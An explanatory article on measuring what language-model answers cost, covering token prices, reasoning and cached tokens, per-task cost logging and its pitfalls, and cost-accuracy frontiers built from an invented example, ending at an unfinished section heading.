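# Counting the Cost of Language-Model Answers: Token Accounting, Cost-Accuracy Frontiers and Diminishing Returns from Deliberation

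## What a language-model system spends on an answer

A language model is a program that produces text by extending the text it receives, one small piece at a time. Each piece takes computation, which requires hardware, electricity, time and money. Cost accounting for language models compares the resources used with the quality of the answers. The cost per question varies because the same model can answer the same question within seconds or work on it for many minutes. Longer work often, but not always, produces a more accurate answer.

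People usually use a language model as part of a system, which also includes the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. A call is one request from the system to the model, together with the model's response. A simple chatbot may need one call per question, while a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests may need a hundred. A configuration is a way of running a system with a fixed model, reasoning setting, number of samples and procedure. Deliberation is any extra computation that a configuration uses on a question before its final answer.

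### Tokens and their prices

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and providers charge by the million tokens. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens, so the same text can yield different token counts. The difference is usually small. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran several mainstream tokenizers over one model's complete answers and got totals within 10% of each other. Their paper, *OckBench*, presents a benchmark that records both tokens and accuracy on 200 mathematics, coding and science questions. But *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a program that picks a model for each tool-using request, reports a case where Qwen-3.5-9B's tokenizer produced about twice as many input tokens as GPT-5-nano's. Qwen also generated more output, and it cost 29% more per query despite its lower list price.

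A price list separates several classes of token. Input tokens are the text that goes into a call: instructions, the question, documents and, in a long conversation, everything that came before. Output tokens are what the model generates. Cached input is input whose opening stretch matches that of a recent call, so that the provider can reuse stored intermediate results instead of computing them again. In the autumn of 2026 the lists of OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, gave these standard prices in dollars per million tokens:

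| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.075 | 3.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output costs five times as much as input in every row. The usual explanation is that hardware can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate output token by token. Cached input costs a fortieth of the fresh price for Fable 5.2 and a tenth for the other three. There are also smaller charges. OpenAI charges for writing text into the cache ($12.50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, for a copy that lasts 30 minutes), and Google charges by the hour for keeping it there. OpenAI also charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the price of the tokens the searches add.

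Reasoning tokens are the part of the output that a model generates while working towards an answer, and the user normally does not see them. OpenAI introduced them with its o1 models in September 2024. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out at the time that customers would pay for them as output even though the response left them out. Google's output price likewise covers "thinking tokens". OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, prints a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. That leaves 162 tokens at most for the visible answer. To price such a call, OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card* gives the formula

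charge = (input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000.

The usage record includes cached tokens in the input total, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, so one has to subtract them before applying the full input rate. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the sample call costs 6.0 cents, of which 5.1 cents (85%) pays for reasoning. If a call reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays but receives no answer. OpenAI therefore advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

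A share of 85% is on the low side, since *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts reasoning tokens' median share of the cost at 94.7% across benchmark runs with reasoning switched on. Costs divide differently for agents, which take many steps and reread a long history at each one. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software-repair tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Fresh input made up 13.4% of the cost and cached input the rest, with a cache hit rate of 96.3%. Smékal warns that these shares depend on the price schedule and the hit rate, so they do not carry over to other models.

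Because so much of the bill is hidden output, list prices predict it poorly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the total cost for every pair. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. The figure rose to 32% in a revised version of the paper with twelve sets of tasks. On one competition problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the same correct answer by much the same route, but GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens and Gemini used 12,335. Gemini cost 2.5 times as much despite its lower list price. When the researchers set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

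### Five ways of spending more on one question

Two pieces of work run in series when one depends on the other's result, and in parallel when they can run at the same time. The arrangement has little effect on the number of tokens but greatly affects how long the user waits.

The simplest form of deliberation is longer reasoning within a single call. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the model generates them one at a time. Providers let customers adjust the amount of reasoning through an effort setting, which for OpenAI's models can range from "none" to "xhigh". OpenAI's rate card applies the same token prices at all reasoning levels unless it notes otherwise, so a higher setting costs more because the model generates more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran its test suite on Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings and counted 13.1 million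 output tokens at the lowest and 143.7 million at the highest.

A system can also ask the same question several times and return the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so each call may bring a different answer. The samples are independent and can all run in parallel. Voting works only when different samples can give exactly the same answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. For program code or a mathematical proof, a checker has to choose instead, which can be a set of tests, proof-checking software or another model. If the checker is reliable, wrong samples do no harm beyond the tokens they use, so a system can draw a very large number of them. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites the programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15%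 with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. To save money, a system can draw one sample at a time and stop at the first that passes, but then the samples no longer run in parallel.

In self-revision, the model rereads its own draft, looks for faults and writes another. The rounds run one after another, and the earlier drafts count again as input tokens in each round. Reflexion, a coding agent that Kapoor and colleagues re-tested, works this way. It runs the model's program, and if a test fails, the model writes down what went wrong before trying again.

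In debate, several instances of a model, or several different models, answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote or a judge decides the final answer. The instances run in parallel within a round, but each round has to wait for the previous one to finish. The amount of input grows quickly with the size of the group. Each of n debaters reads n − 1 answers, so every round of reading adds n(n − 1) answers of input, which is 6 for three debaters and 90 for ten.

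The last form is agent steps with tools. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a test run, the system carries it out, and the next model call includes the result. The steps therefore run in series, and each call usually includes the whole history so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call reads 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together read about five million. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, this input would cost about $50 without caching, and about $6 if the cache supplied everything except the newest 1,000 tokens each time. Runs of this length are now ordinary. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported an average of 103 passes and more than 36 minutes per task for Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort. An agent can shorten the wait by handing parts of the job to subagents that work in parallel. Anthropic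 says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand of them.

### Five measures of cost, and how they disagree

Token counts are the easiest measure to collect because the provider reports them with every call. But they do not reflect the model's size, and a large model uses far more computation per token than a small one.

Counting arithmetic operations corrects for model size. The rule of thumb is two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter per generated token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and many large models use only some of them for any one token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. The rule leaves out the processing of the input and attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer. *Kinetics* (2025)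 argues that when models deliberate at length, resource use depends mainly on attention rather than parameter count. Outsiders also cannot apply the rule to a model whose maker keeps its size secret.

The monetary cost of an answer is the tokens used multiplied by their prices, plus fees. It reflects the provider's hardware costs and commercial plans as well as the work done, and it can change over time for the same tokens. Google's prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, double on January 1, 2027. Waiting time runs from the question to the end of the answer and depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, regardless of what runs in parallel. Energy is the electricity the hardware uses. Du and colleagues cite research that ties it closely to output length, but it also depends on the hardware and on how many requests a machine serves at once. A usage record like OpenAI's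 sample does not include it.

Three models from one family are enough to compare measurements in tokens, operations and money. The accuracy, token and price figures below come from OckBench, and the operation counts assume two operations per active parameter for each token.

| Model | Accuracy | Output tokens per question | Active parameters | Operations per question | Output cost, 200 questions |
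|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | 9 billion | 2,090 trillion | $3.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 46.0% | 43,364 | 3 billion | 260 trillion | $8.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 67.5% | 26,178 | 17 billion | 890 trillion | $12.30 |

Ranking the three models by tokens gives the reverse of ranking them by price, and ranking them by operations matches neither order. The 35B model generates two thirds more tokens than the 397B model but performs less than a third of the arithmetic. The 9B model performs more than twice the arithmetic of the 397B model for less than a third of the price. One reason may be that a provider has to keep all 397 billion parameters in memory, whether or not they are active. These three models differ greatly in accuracy, but token counts and prices can also give opposite rankings when accuracy is nearly equal. On OckBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort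 answered 82.5% of the questions correctly, using 83,585 tokens per question and costing $4.70 in total. GPT-5.4 at medium effort answered 82.0% correctly, using 3,177 tokens per question and costing $9.50 in total.

Waiting time stops tracking the other measures when work runs in parallel. For example, a model could answer a question with a single chain of reasoning 6,000 tokens long or with a vote over five parallel samples of 2,000 tokens each. The vote generates 10,000 tokens, so it needs more arithmetic and money and, on a busy server, more energy. But at 69 tokens per second, the speed that Artificial Analysis lists for Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, the chain takes 87 seconds and the vote 29. Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 doubles the token prices and delivers up to 2.5 times the speed. Even without parallel sampling or fast modes, operation counts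 are a poor guide to delay. *The Framework Tax* (2023) notes that some operations run in parallel much more readily than others.

Energy use is harder to determine. If the same two configurations ran on a machine with no other users, the hardware would have to read the model's parameters from memory at each step. One reading can serve all five samples at once, so the vote would need 2,000 readings and the chain 6,000. The vote would probably use less energy despite its extra tokens and arithmetic. Price and energy use can also move in opposite directions. Google halves its token prices for jobs sent through its batch service. A job that moves there and uses 50% more tokens costs 25% less than before, but should still use more energy.

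Because the measures disagree this much, the choice of measure can decide which system looks efficient. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warned that no single indicator suffices and that researchers can mislead, perhaps without knowing it, by reporting only the ones that favour their model. The right measure to report depends on who will use it. A buyer choosing a product needs the price, while a user cares about waiting time. A scientist who wants to know whether one method beats another, or has merely used more computation, needs operation counts, which do not change with prices. Token counts show how wordy a model is and let anyone reprice an old experiment at today's rates. Energy use matters to data-centre operators and anyone who must account for emissions.

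Kapoor and colleagues distinguish firmly between the scientist and the buyer, and give an example of a seller blurring the distinction. The French developer Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart that used active parameters as a proxy for cost. On that chart Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project by the same group, which plots the accuracy of agents against both dollars and tokens.

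An accuracy score reported without any measure of resource use doesn't show whether a system is better or only used more resources, because extra deliberation can raise accuracy with no change to the model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a single set of Qwen-4B weights with thinking switched off and on. With thinking off, the model answered 53.0% of the questions correctly and used 1,943 tokens on average; with thinking on, it answered 77.1% correctly and used 8,728. A ranking by accuracy alone would make these results look like those of two different models, one much stronger than the other. Elaborate agents can create the same impression, and Kapoor and colleagues found several that did no better than simple repeated attempts.

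## From a log of calls to a cost per task

Providers charge for each call, but accuracy is scored by task, and a single task may take many calls, some of which fail. To report cost alongside accuracy, an evaluator has to record every call and the task it served, then add up the charges for each task.

### The call record and the sum

A record needs these fields for each call:

| Field | Purpose |
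|---|---|
| Task and run | Groups the calls that served one question |
| Configuration | Keeps different ways of running the system apart |
| Attempt and role | Separates first tries from retries, and a draft from a critique or a judge's verdict |
| Model version | Gives both the name the system requested and the name the provider returned |
| Token counts | Fresh input, cache reads, cache writes and output, with reasoning as a part of output |
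| Start and end time | Gives the waiting time |
| Status | Success, error, refusal or cut-off at the token limit |
| Prices on that date, and fees | Turns the counts into money |

The model version matters because a provider can change which model it serves under the same name. Kapoor and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model on the day that version was released, but kept the old name.

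OpenAI's formula needs two additions, cache writes and fees. With token counts n and prices p in dollars per million tokens, the cost of one call is

c = (n_fresh × p_fresh + n_read × p_read + n_write × p_write + n_output × p_output) ÷ 1,000,000 + fees.

Fresh input here means input that the provider neither read from its cache nor wrote to it. Anthropic's interface divides its charges into the same four classes, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents. Fees cover anything with a price of its own, such as a web search. The cost per task is then

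cost per task = sum of c over all calls ÷ (number of tasks × number of runs).

The sum covers every call the configuration made, including calls that failed. A retry after an error belongs to the same run and raises its cost. A planned repeat of the whole test, which researchers use to measure random variation, adds to the sum but also to the number of runs.

### What existing tools record

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses a program called a harness to run agents on benchmark tasks and collect the results. Kapoor and colleagues built its record-keeping on two existing libraries. Weave records each call to a model or tool, along with its settings and token usage, and LiteLLM provides a common interface to models from many providers. The harness starts Weave with an identifier for the run and attaches a task identifier to every call that follows, so the evaluator can group calls by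 task without changing the agent's code. HAL then converts the tokens to dollars using a price table, dated September 24, 2025 in the published results. The record-keeping depends on the libraries working properly, and one bug in Weave took months to fix even though the researchers were in direct contact with its engineers.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, writes a log for each evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the model and its settings, a status, every test item with its score, and the input and output tokens used. To save space, Inspect normally keeps the full text of only the first few calls to each model and of calls that fail, but users can set it to keep everything. For most large providers, it also records the identifier and outcome of each request, including retries, except in batch mode. When a user resumes an interrupted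 evaluation, Inspect reuses the finished items and writes a second log. Only the first log covers the spending on unfinished items, so to get the total cost an evaluator has to add up both logs and count the reused items once.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, provides a set of agreed field names for logging model calls. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines each call as one "span", a timed record of a single operation. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the requested and returned model, the conversation, the reason generation stopped, and five token counts: input, output, cache reads, cache writes and reasoning. The input count should include both kinds of cached tokens, and the output count should include reasoning tokens. The list has no price field, so the evaluator has to combine the log with a price list for the day of the calls.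 Old logs may also lack some of the token counts. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the cache fields were added in version 1.40 of the conventions and the reasoning field in version 1.41.

### An example with six configurations

In an invented example, a million tokens cost $2 as input, $0.20 as cached input and $10 as output, and writing to the cache is free. Each task is a 2,500-token written case, such as a patient's history, that ends in a question.

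A model that answers in 500 tokens costs $0.010 per case, half for input and half for output. If it reasons first and generates 2,500 tokens in total, the cost is $0.030. Self-revision takes three calls, which produce a draft, a 300-token critique and a 500-token revised answer. The input to each call includes the case and everything the model has written so far.

| Call | Case text | Earlier drafts and critiques | Output | Cost with caching | Cost without |
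|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2,500 | 0 | 500 | $0.0100 | $0.0100 |
| Critique | 2,500 | 500 | 300 | $0.0045 | $0.0090 |
| Revision | 2,500 | 800 | 500 | $0.0071 | $0.0116 |
| Total | | | | $0.0216 | $0.0306 |

The column with caching assumes that the cache supplies the case text, and only the case text, on the second and third calls.

Now suppose that an evaluator runs six configurations on 200 such cases:

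| Configuration | Cost per case | Seconds per case | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small model | $0.002 | 1 | 140 |
| B: larger model | $0.010 | 4 | 160 |
| F: larger model with self-revision | $0.0216 | 10 | 164 |
| C: larger model with long reasoning | $0.030 | 20 | 172 |
| D: five parallel samples with a vote | $0.050 | 5 | 168 |
| E: debate | $0.150 | 60 | 174 |

Configuration A uses as many tokens as B, at a fifth of the price per token. D costs five times as much as B because its five samples start at the same time, so none can reuse case text cached by another. If the last four samples could use the cache, D would cost $0.032. D takes a second longer than B because the vote has to wait for the slowest sample. The debate's cost and time are assumptions, as are all the counts of correct answers.

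### Tokens counted twice or not at all

Some usage records include reasoning tokens in the output count, and others list them separately. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which compares language models with cheaper models that turn text into numerical vectors, had to handle both formats. Google's Gemini interface reports reasoning tokens separately, while OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, includes them in the output count. A script written for one format will miscalculate costs from the other. If 2,000 of the 2,500 output tokens in configuration C are reasoning tokens, a script that counts them twice will put the cost at $0.050 per case instead of $0.030.

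Leaving out reasoning tokens can distort the cost more than counting them twice. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 1.8 million tokens of ordinary output and 8.6 million of reasoning, and the total cost was $154.14. Had the researchers missed the separate reasoning count, they would have calculated about $51.

Cached tokens can cause similar errors, because OpenAI's input total includes them while Anthropic's interface lists fresh input separately. If an evaluator charges all of configuration F's input at the full rate and then adds the cached tokens at the cached rate, the cost per case is $0.0316. Ignoring the cache discount gives $0.0306. Either mistake makes F appear to cost more than C, which answers eight more cases correctly. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge making the second mistake in HAL, where they priced all input to SWE-Agent, a coding agent, as fresh even though it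 used caching.

The error is larger for agents, which get most of their input from the cache. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records. Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of 3,000 tokens of fresh input, 2.31 million of cache reads, 150,000 of cache writes and 16,100 of output per attempt, which cost $1.56 at October 2026 list prices. Pricing the cache reads as fresh input would have given more than $10. Leaving out the cache writes, which are easy to forget because some providers don't charge extra for them, would have cut the $1.56 by almost half.

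How often input comes from the cache can affect cost more than list prices do. In that test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had identical prices for fresh input, cache reads and output, yet Sol cost $0.62 per attempt and Argon $2.45. Argon generated almost six times as much output, but most of the gap came from its 910,600 tokens of fresh input per attempt, which alone cost $1.82. Sol had 4,100 tokens of fresh input and 110,000 of cache writes. A raw token total would not show these differences, so *Agentic-imodels* (2026) gives cache reads a separate column and warns readers not to compare the two columns as if they measured the same computation.

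When a system makes several calls, the output of one call often becomes part of the input to the next. Those tokens should be counted twice, because the provider charges once for generating them and again for reading them. For its runs with tools, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of research problems in physics, instead counts output and reasoning tokens only from the final round and includes text from earlier rounds as input. Since the paper calculates costs from these counts, it seems to price tokens generated in earlier rounds at the input rate at most. Under this method, configuration F would cost $0.0136, because the output charges for the draft and the critique would be left out.

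### Missing calls

Failed calls can cost as much as successful ones. If configuration C reaches its token limit on 10 of the 200 cases and the system retries each one, the provider charges for 210 calls. The cost per case is then $0.0315, but an evaluator who counts only the successful calls will report $0.030. The gap can be much larger for an agent that crashes after an hour of work.

Retries are hard to count because several layers of software can make them. The request counter in Pydantic's agent library omits retries made by the provider's client software and by the network layer. The library does count the tokens and cost of responses it received and rejected.

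Providers normally don't charge for requests they refuse because the customer has exceeded a rate limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents neither retried after such an error nor reported it, so the harness marked the task as wrong. A configuration with many of these failures will look cheaper and less accurate than it is. Gaps in the log also lower the average token count and cost. *TreasuryQA Bench* reports that one attempt with the model Kimi left no record of either and counts as zero. This makes little difference with about 210 attempts per agent.

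Leaving out a whole class of calls is more serious. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, studied a system that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In the standard version, GPT-4.1 writes each note, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks it against the conversation and may send it back for revision. In the alternative version, a small model on a local computer writes the notes, and GPT-4.1 takes over only those that still fail after three rounds. On 250 conversations, the change reduced spending on GPT-4.1 from $2.50 to $0.73. But the small model needed more revisions, so checking calls rose from 4,246 to 9,055 and the total cost rose from $29.28 to $51.04.

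An evaluator who counted only the writing would have reported a 71% saving for a system that costs 74% more. Even the full total somewhat understates the alternative version's cost, because it counts the small model's work as free, although the local computer and its electricity cost money.

The cost per task should include the checking calls because the system cannot release a note without them. If a model grades answers only for a benchmark, the evaluator should report its cost separately, since nobody using the system in practice would pay for the grading. Other choices of what to count can make sense for particular purposes. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) counts only the agent's own calls and the calls that summarise its context. That is enough to compare ways of caching, but a buyer whose agent also pays for searches would need to count those too.

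### Bills, estimates and prices per token

A cost in dollars may come from an invoice, from a charge that a service reports with each call, or from token counts and a price list. These can differ for the same work. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 925 decisions about how urgently a patient needs care. It used the vendors' price lists for two models and OpenRouter's reported charges for the other three. Its main table ignores the cache discount for DeepSeek Flash, so the cost shown is 3.6% higher than the discounted cost. The paper discloses these choices and describes the results as "estimates, not invoices". Mixing sources doesn't change which model costs more when one costs seven times as much as the other, as GPT Sol did compared with DeepSeek Flash, but it could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal costs.

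Cost estimates are less reliable when the log lacks token counts. Fatehi and colleagues had not logged the tokens of their checking calls, so they rebuilt each prompt afterwards, counted its tokens with a stand-in tokenizer, and assumed 250 output tokens per call. They calculated that a 50% error in that assumption would change the cost per note by about 30%. The order of the two versions would stay the same, because both use the same checker.

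Another shortcut is to measure the cost of a few calls and multiply. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) estimated the cost of grading students' conversations by sending 20 of them to each model. For one model, the estimate was $2.81 per thousand calls at medium effort and $1.91 at high effort, because the model used more reasoning tokens at medium effort. The model may usually do this, but with only 20 conversations, a few long chains of reasoning could produce the same result.

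The crudest method is to treat the price per million tokens as the cost, regardless of how many tokens are used. The price reversals that Chen and colleagues found show how misleading this can be. The method also hides the cost of extra reasoning. In the invented example, B and C have identical token prices, but C costs three times as much per case.

### Timing under load

The waiting time for a task runs from the start of its first call to the end of its last. Adding up the lengths of the calls overstates the wait when calls overlap. For configuration D, the sum is about 20 seconds, but the user waits only five. Dividing the length of a batch by the number of calls understates the wait when calls run in parallel. You et al. sent their requests four at a time, and GPT Luna made 925 decisions in 381 seconds, or 0.41 seconds each, but the median request took 1.06 seconds.

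Evaluators run many tasks at once because a large benchmark could otherwise take weeks. But hundreds of parallel agents hit rate limits and compete for servers, and the measured times also include starting up virtual machines. Kapoor and colleagues collected timings for HAL under these conditions and do not consider them reliable. They plan to time a small sample of tasks one after another. In separate runs, You and colleagues timed two of their models, and they took the accuracy figures from the original runs. This is sensible if the configuration stays the same, although one timed run cannot show how a service's speed varies from hour to hour.

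### Skewed costs and long sessions

Costs per task are usually skewed, especially for agents, because a run can't cost less than zero but can go on for a very long time. Suppose an agent spends $0.50 on each of 90 tasks out of 100 and gets stuck in a loop on the other ten, which cost $10 each. The median cost is $0.50, the mean is $1.45 and the 95th percentile is $10. Someone planning a budget needs the mean, which gives the total bill when multiplied by the number of tasks. The median describes an ordinary task, and the 95th percentile helps set a spending limit for a single run.

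When costs are skewed, the mean from a small sample can be far from the true mean. If an evaluator tests this agent on 20 tasks, there is a 12% chance that none of them will trigger a loop, and the reported mean will then be $0.50, about a third of the true figure. More runs would make the estimate more reliable, but they cost money. Kapoor and colleagues ran most HAL configurations only once because repeating them was too expensive, so they could not give confidence intervals for most results.

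Long sessions also raise costs, because the model rereads a growing history on each call. If a user gives configuration B ten cases in a single conversation, then on the tenth the model has to read the nine earlier cases and answers as well as the new case, a total of 29,500 tokens. That call costs $0.064 without caching and about $0.015 with it, compared with $0.010 for the same case in a fresh conversation. If the cache expires during a long break, the next call is billed at the full rate for the entire history.

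When Arena, a company that ranks models on real users' work, introduced costs per task, it first divided more than 1.7 million agent sessions into tasks, so that several exchanges about one piece of sheet music would count as a single task. A simple average over all tasks would have penalised models that people liked to keep using, because their sessions were longer and carried more context. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of each session. This makes the comparison fairer, but it will understate the bill of anyone who regularly works in long sessions. Arena also lets readers compare models at the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles of cost.

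### Whether customers can audit hidden tokens

A customer with the provider's tokenizer can check part of a bill by counting the tokens in the visible answer and most of the input. Reasoning tokens are harder to check when the provider hides the text, because the customer receives only a number. The customer can use the request identifiers in a log such as Inspect's to ask about a particular charge, but the provider's records are the only evidence of how much the model generated.

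When token counts are unavailable, thinking time can be used to estimate cost roughly. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports a mathematical result obtained through long conversations with chatbots under ordinary subscriptions, which gave no token counts. To estimate the cost at developer prices, the paper adds up 230,676 seconds of displayed thinking time over 131 responses and assumes 30 tokens per second. That gives 6.9 million tokens, or about $1,246 at GPT-5.4 Pro's price of $180 per million. The paper calls this a rough estimate because displayed time may only loosely follow the number of tokens. At 60 tokens per second, the estimate would double. If a provider runs several chains of reasoning at once, displayed time is an even less reliable guide to the total.

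Such a check could expose a count that is impossibly high for the time taken, but not an overcharge of 10 or 20%. Customers can do better with open-weight models, which anyone may download. They can run the model themselves, count all of its reasoning, and compare the usual amount with the amount a hosting company bills for similar questions. This works for averages over many calls, not for a single call. For models with hidden reasoning, a cost per task relies on the provider's count, and anyone reporting it should say so.

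### What to publish so that others can reprice the results

The most important figures to publish for repricing are the average numbers of tokens of each class per task, for each configuration and each model within it. Configuration F averages 3,800 tokens of fresh input, 5,000 of cached input and 1,300 of output per task. A reader can use these three averages to work out the cost per task under any price list, with or without a cache discount.

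Calculating the cost of a task requires a separate count for each type of token, because their prices differ. At the example's prices, a million tokens cost $2 if they are all fresh input and $10 if they are all output.

Alongside the token counts, a report should give the price list and its date, the exact model versions, the number of calls, and the share of tasks that failed. It should also explain how it treated retries, caching, tools and judges, and which figures are estimates. *TreasuryQA Bench* comes close to this standard in its cost appendix, which lists the price of each token class for every model and notes that it left out regional surcharges and the higher rates for very long inputs. Readers also need the call records, because a table of averages can't show how costs vary between tasks. Kapoor and colleagues released all of HAL's agent logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens.

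When Fatehi and colleagues applied other prices to the token counts from their clinical notes, the more expensive design became the cheaper one. With a generator at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a checker at $1 and $5, the version with the small model would cost $20.91, compared with $23.19 for the version that always uses the large one. This calculation assumes that the new models would use as many tokens as the old ones and pass the same notes, which only a new experiment could confirm. Repricing is safest when only the model's price has changed.

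## The cost-accuracy frontier

An evaluator who knows the cost per task and the accuracy of several configurations can plot each one as a point on a chart, with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. For most pairs of configurations, the choice is a trade-off between lower cost and higher accuracy, but in some pairs one configuration is at least as good on both measures.

Configuration X dominates configuration Y if X is at least as accurate and at least as cheap as Y, and strictly better on at least one of the two. The configurations that no other configuration dominates form the cost-accuracy frontier. Economists call this a Pareto frontier, after Vilfredo Pareto.

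In the invented example of 200 written cases, configuration C (long reasoning) answers 172 cases correctly at $0.030 each, and D (a vote over five samples) answers 168 at $0.050. C dominates D, so a buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to choose D. The other five configurations are on the frontier. From least to most expensive, they are A (the small model, 140 correct at $0.002), B (the larger model, 160 at $0.010), F (self-revision, 164 at $0.0216), C, and E (debate, 174 at $0.150).

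### Mixtures and the convex hull

No single configuration dominates F, since B is less accurate and C costs more. But a buyer can also divide the cases between B and C. If a random share p of the cases goes to C and the rest to B, the expected results are weighted averages:

cost per case = (1 − p) × $0.010 + p × $0.030

accuracy = (1 − p) × 80% + p × 86%

As p rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line from B to C. At p = 0.58 it costs $0.0216 per case, the same as F, and answers about 83.5% of cases correctly, compared with 82% for F. Sending a third of the cases to C would match F's accuracy at a lower average cost of $0.0167 per case.

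The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Only its upper edge matters here. This edge runs from the cheapest configuration to the most accurate one and passes through or above every point between them. A, B, C and E lie on the edge, and F lies below it.

F is on the frontier only because of the cache discount. Without the discount, F would cost slightly more than C, and C would dominate it.

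### The price of one more correct answer

The incremental cost per additional correct answer is the extra cost of moving from one configuration to another, divided by the extra correct answers gained. For the five configurations on the frontier, the steps over all 200 cases are:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra correct answers | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $1.60 | 20 | $0.08 |
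| B to F | $2.32 | 4 | $0.58 |
| F to C | $1.68 | 8 | $0.21 |
| C to E | $24.00 | 2 | $12.00 |

The price per additional answer falls from $0.58 at F to $0.21 at C, halfway down the table. A buyer willing to pay $0.58 for each of F's additional answers should also be willing to pay $0.21 for each of C's, so nobody should stop at F. Without F, the step from B to C costs $4.00 for 12 more answers, or $0.33 each, and the price rises at every step, from $0.08 to $0.33 to $12. Prices always rise along the hull because its upper edge gets flatter from left to right.

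Health economists use the same procedure to compare treatments. They usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as less. They sort the treatments by cost and discard any that another treatment dominates. For each step from one remaining treatment to the next, they divide the extra cost by the extra benefit to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. If the ratio falls from one step to the next, the treatment between the two steps is subject to "extended dominance", so they discard it, as with F in the example, and recalculate. They then choose the most effective treatment whose ratio is below a threshold, which is the most that the health service will pay for one more quality-adjusted life year.

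A buyer of answers also needs such a threshold. Someone willing to pay 20 cents for an additional correct answer should choose B, and someone willing to pay a dollar should choose C. E makes sense only above $12. Its average cost per correct answer, about $0.17, doesn't show this because it spreads the total cost over all 174 correct answers, although C gets 172 for a fifth of that total.

### Waiting time as the cost

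The chart works with any measure of cost, and changing the measure can change the frontier. Configuration D runs its five samples in parallel and takes 5 seconds per case. When cost is waiting time, D returns to the frontier because the only faster configurations, A (1 second) and B (4 seconds), are less accurate. D now dominates F, which takes 10 seconds and answers four fewer cases correctly.

| Configuration | Measured in money | Measured in waiting time |
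|---|---|---|
| A: small model | On the hull | On the hull |
| B: larger model | On the hull | On the frontier, just below the hull |
| F: self-revision | On the frontier, below the hull | Dominated by D |
| C: long reasoning | On the hull | On the hull |
| D: five samples with a vote | Dominated by C | On the hull |
| E: debate | On the hull | On the hull |

B falls just below the hull because a mixture of A and D with an average wait of 4 seconds would answer 161 cases correctly, one more than B. But averages are less useful for waiting times than for money. Three quarters of the users in that mixture wait 5 seconds, and faster answers for the others don't help a user who needs an answer within 4 seconds. B therefore remains the best choice when there is such a deadline.

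A buyer who cares about both money and time can't rule out any of the six configurations. D is faster than C, F is cheaper than D, and every other pair also involves a trade-off. Each added measure makes it harder for one configuration to dominate another, so a frontier in many measures excludes very few of them.

### Choosing between systems at random

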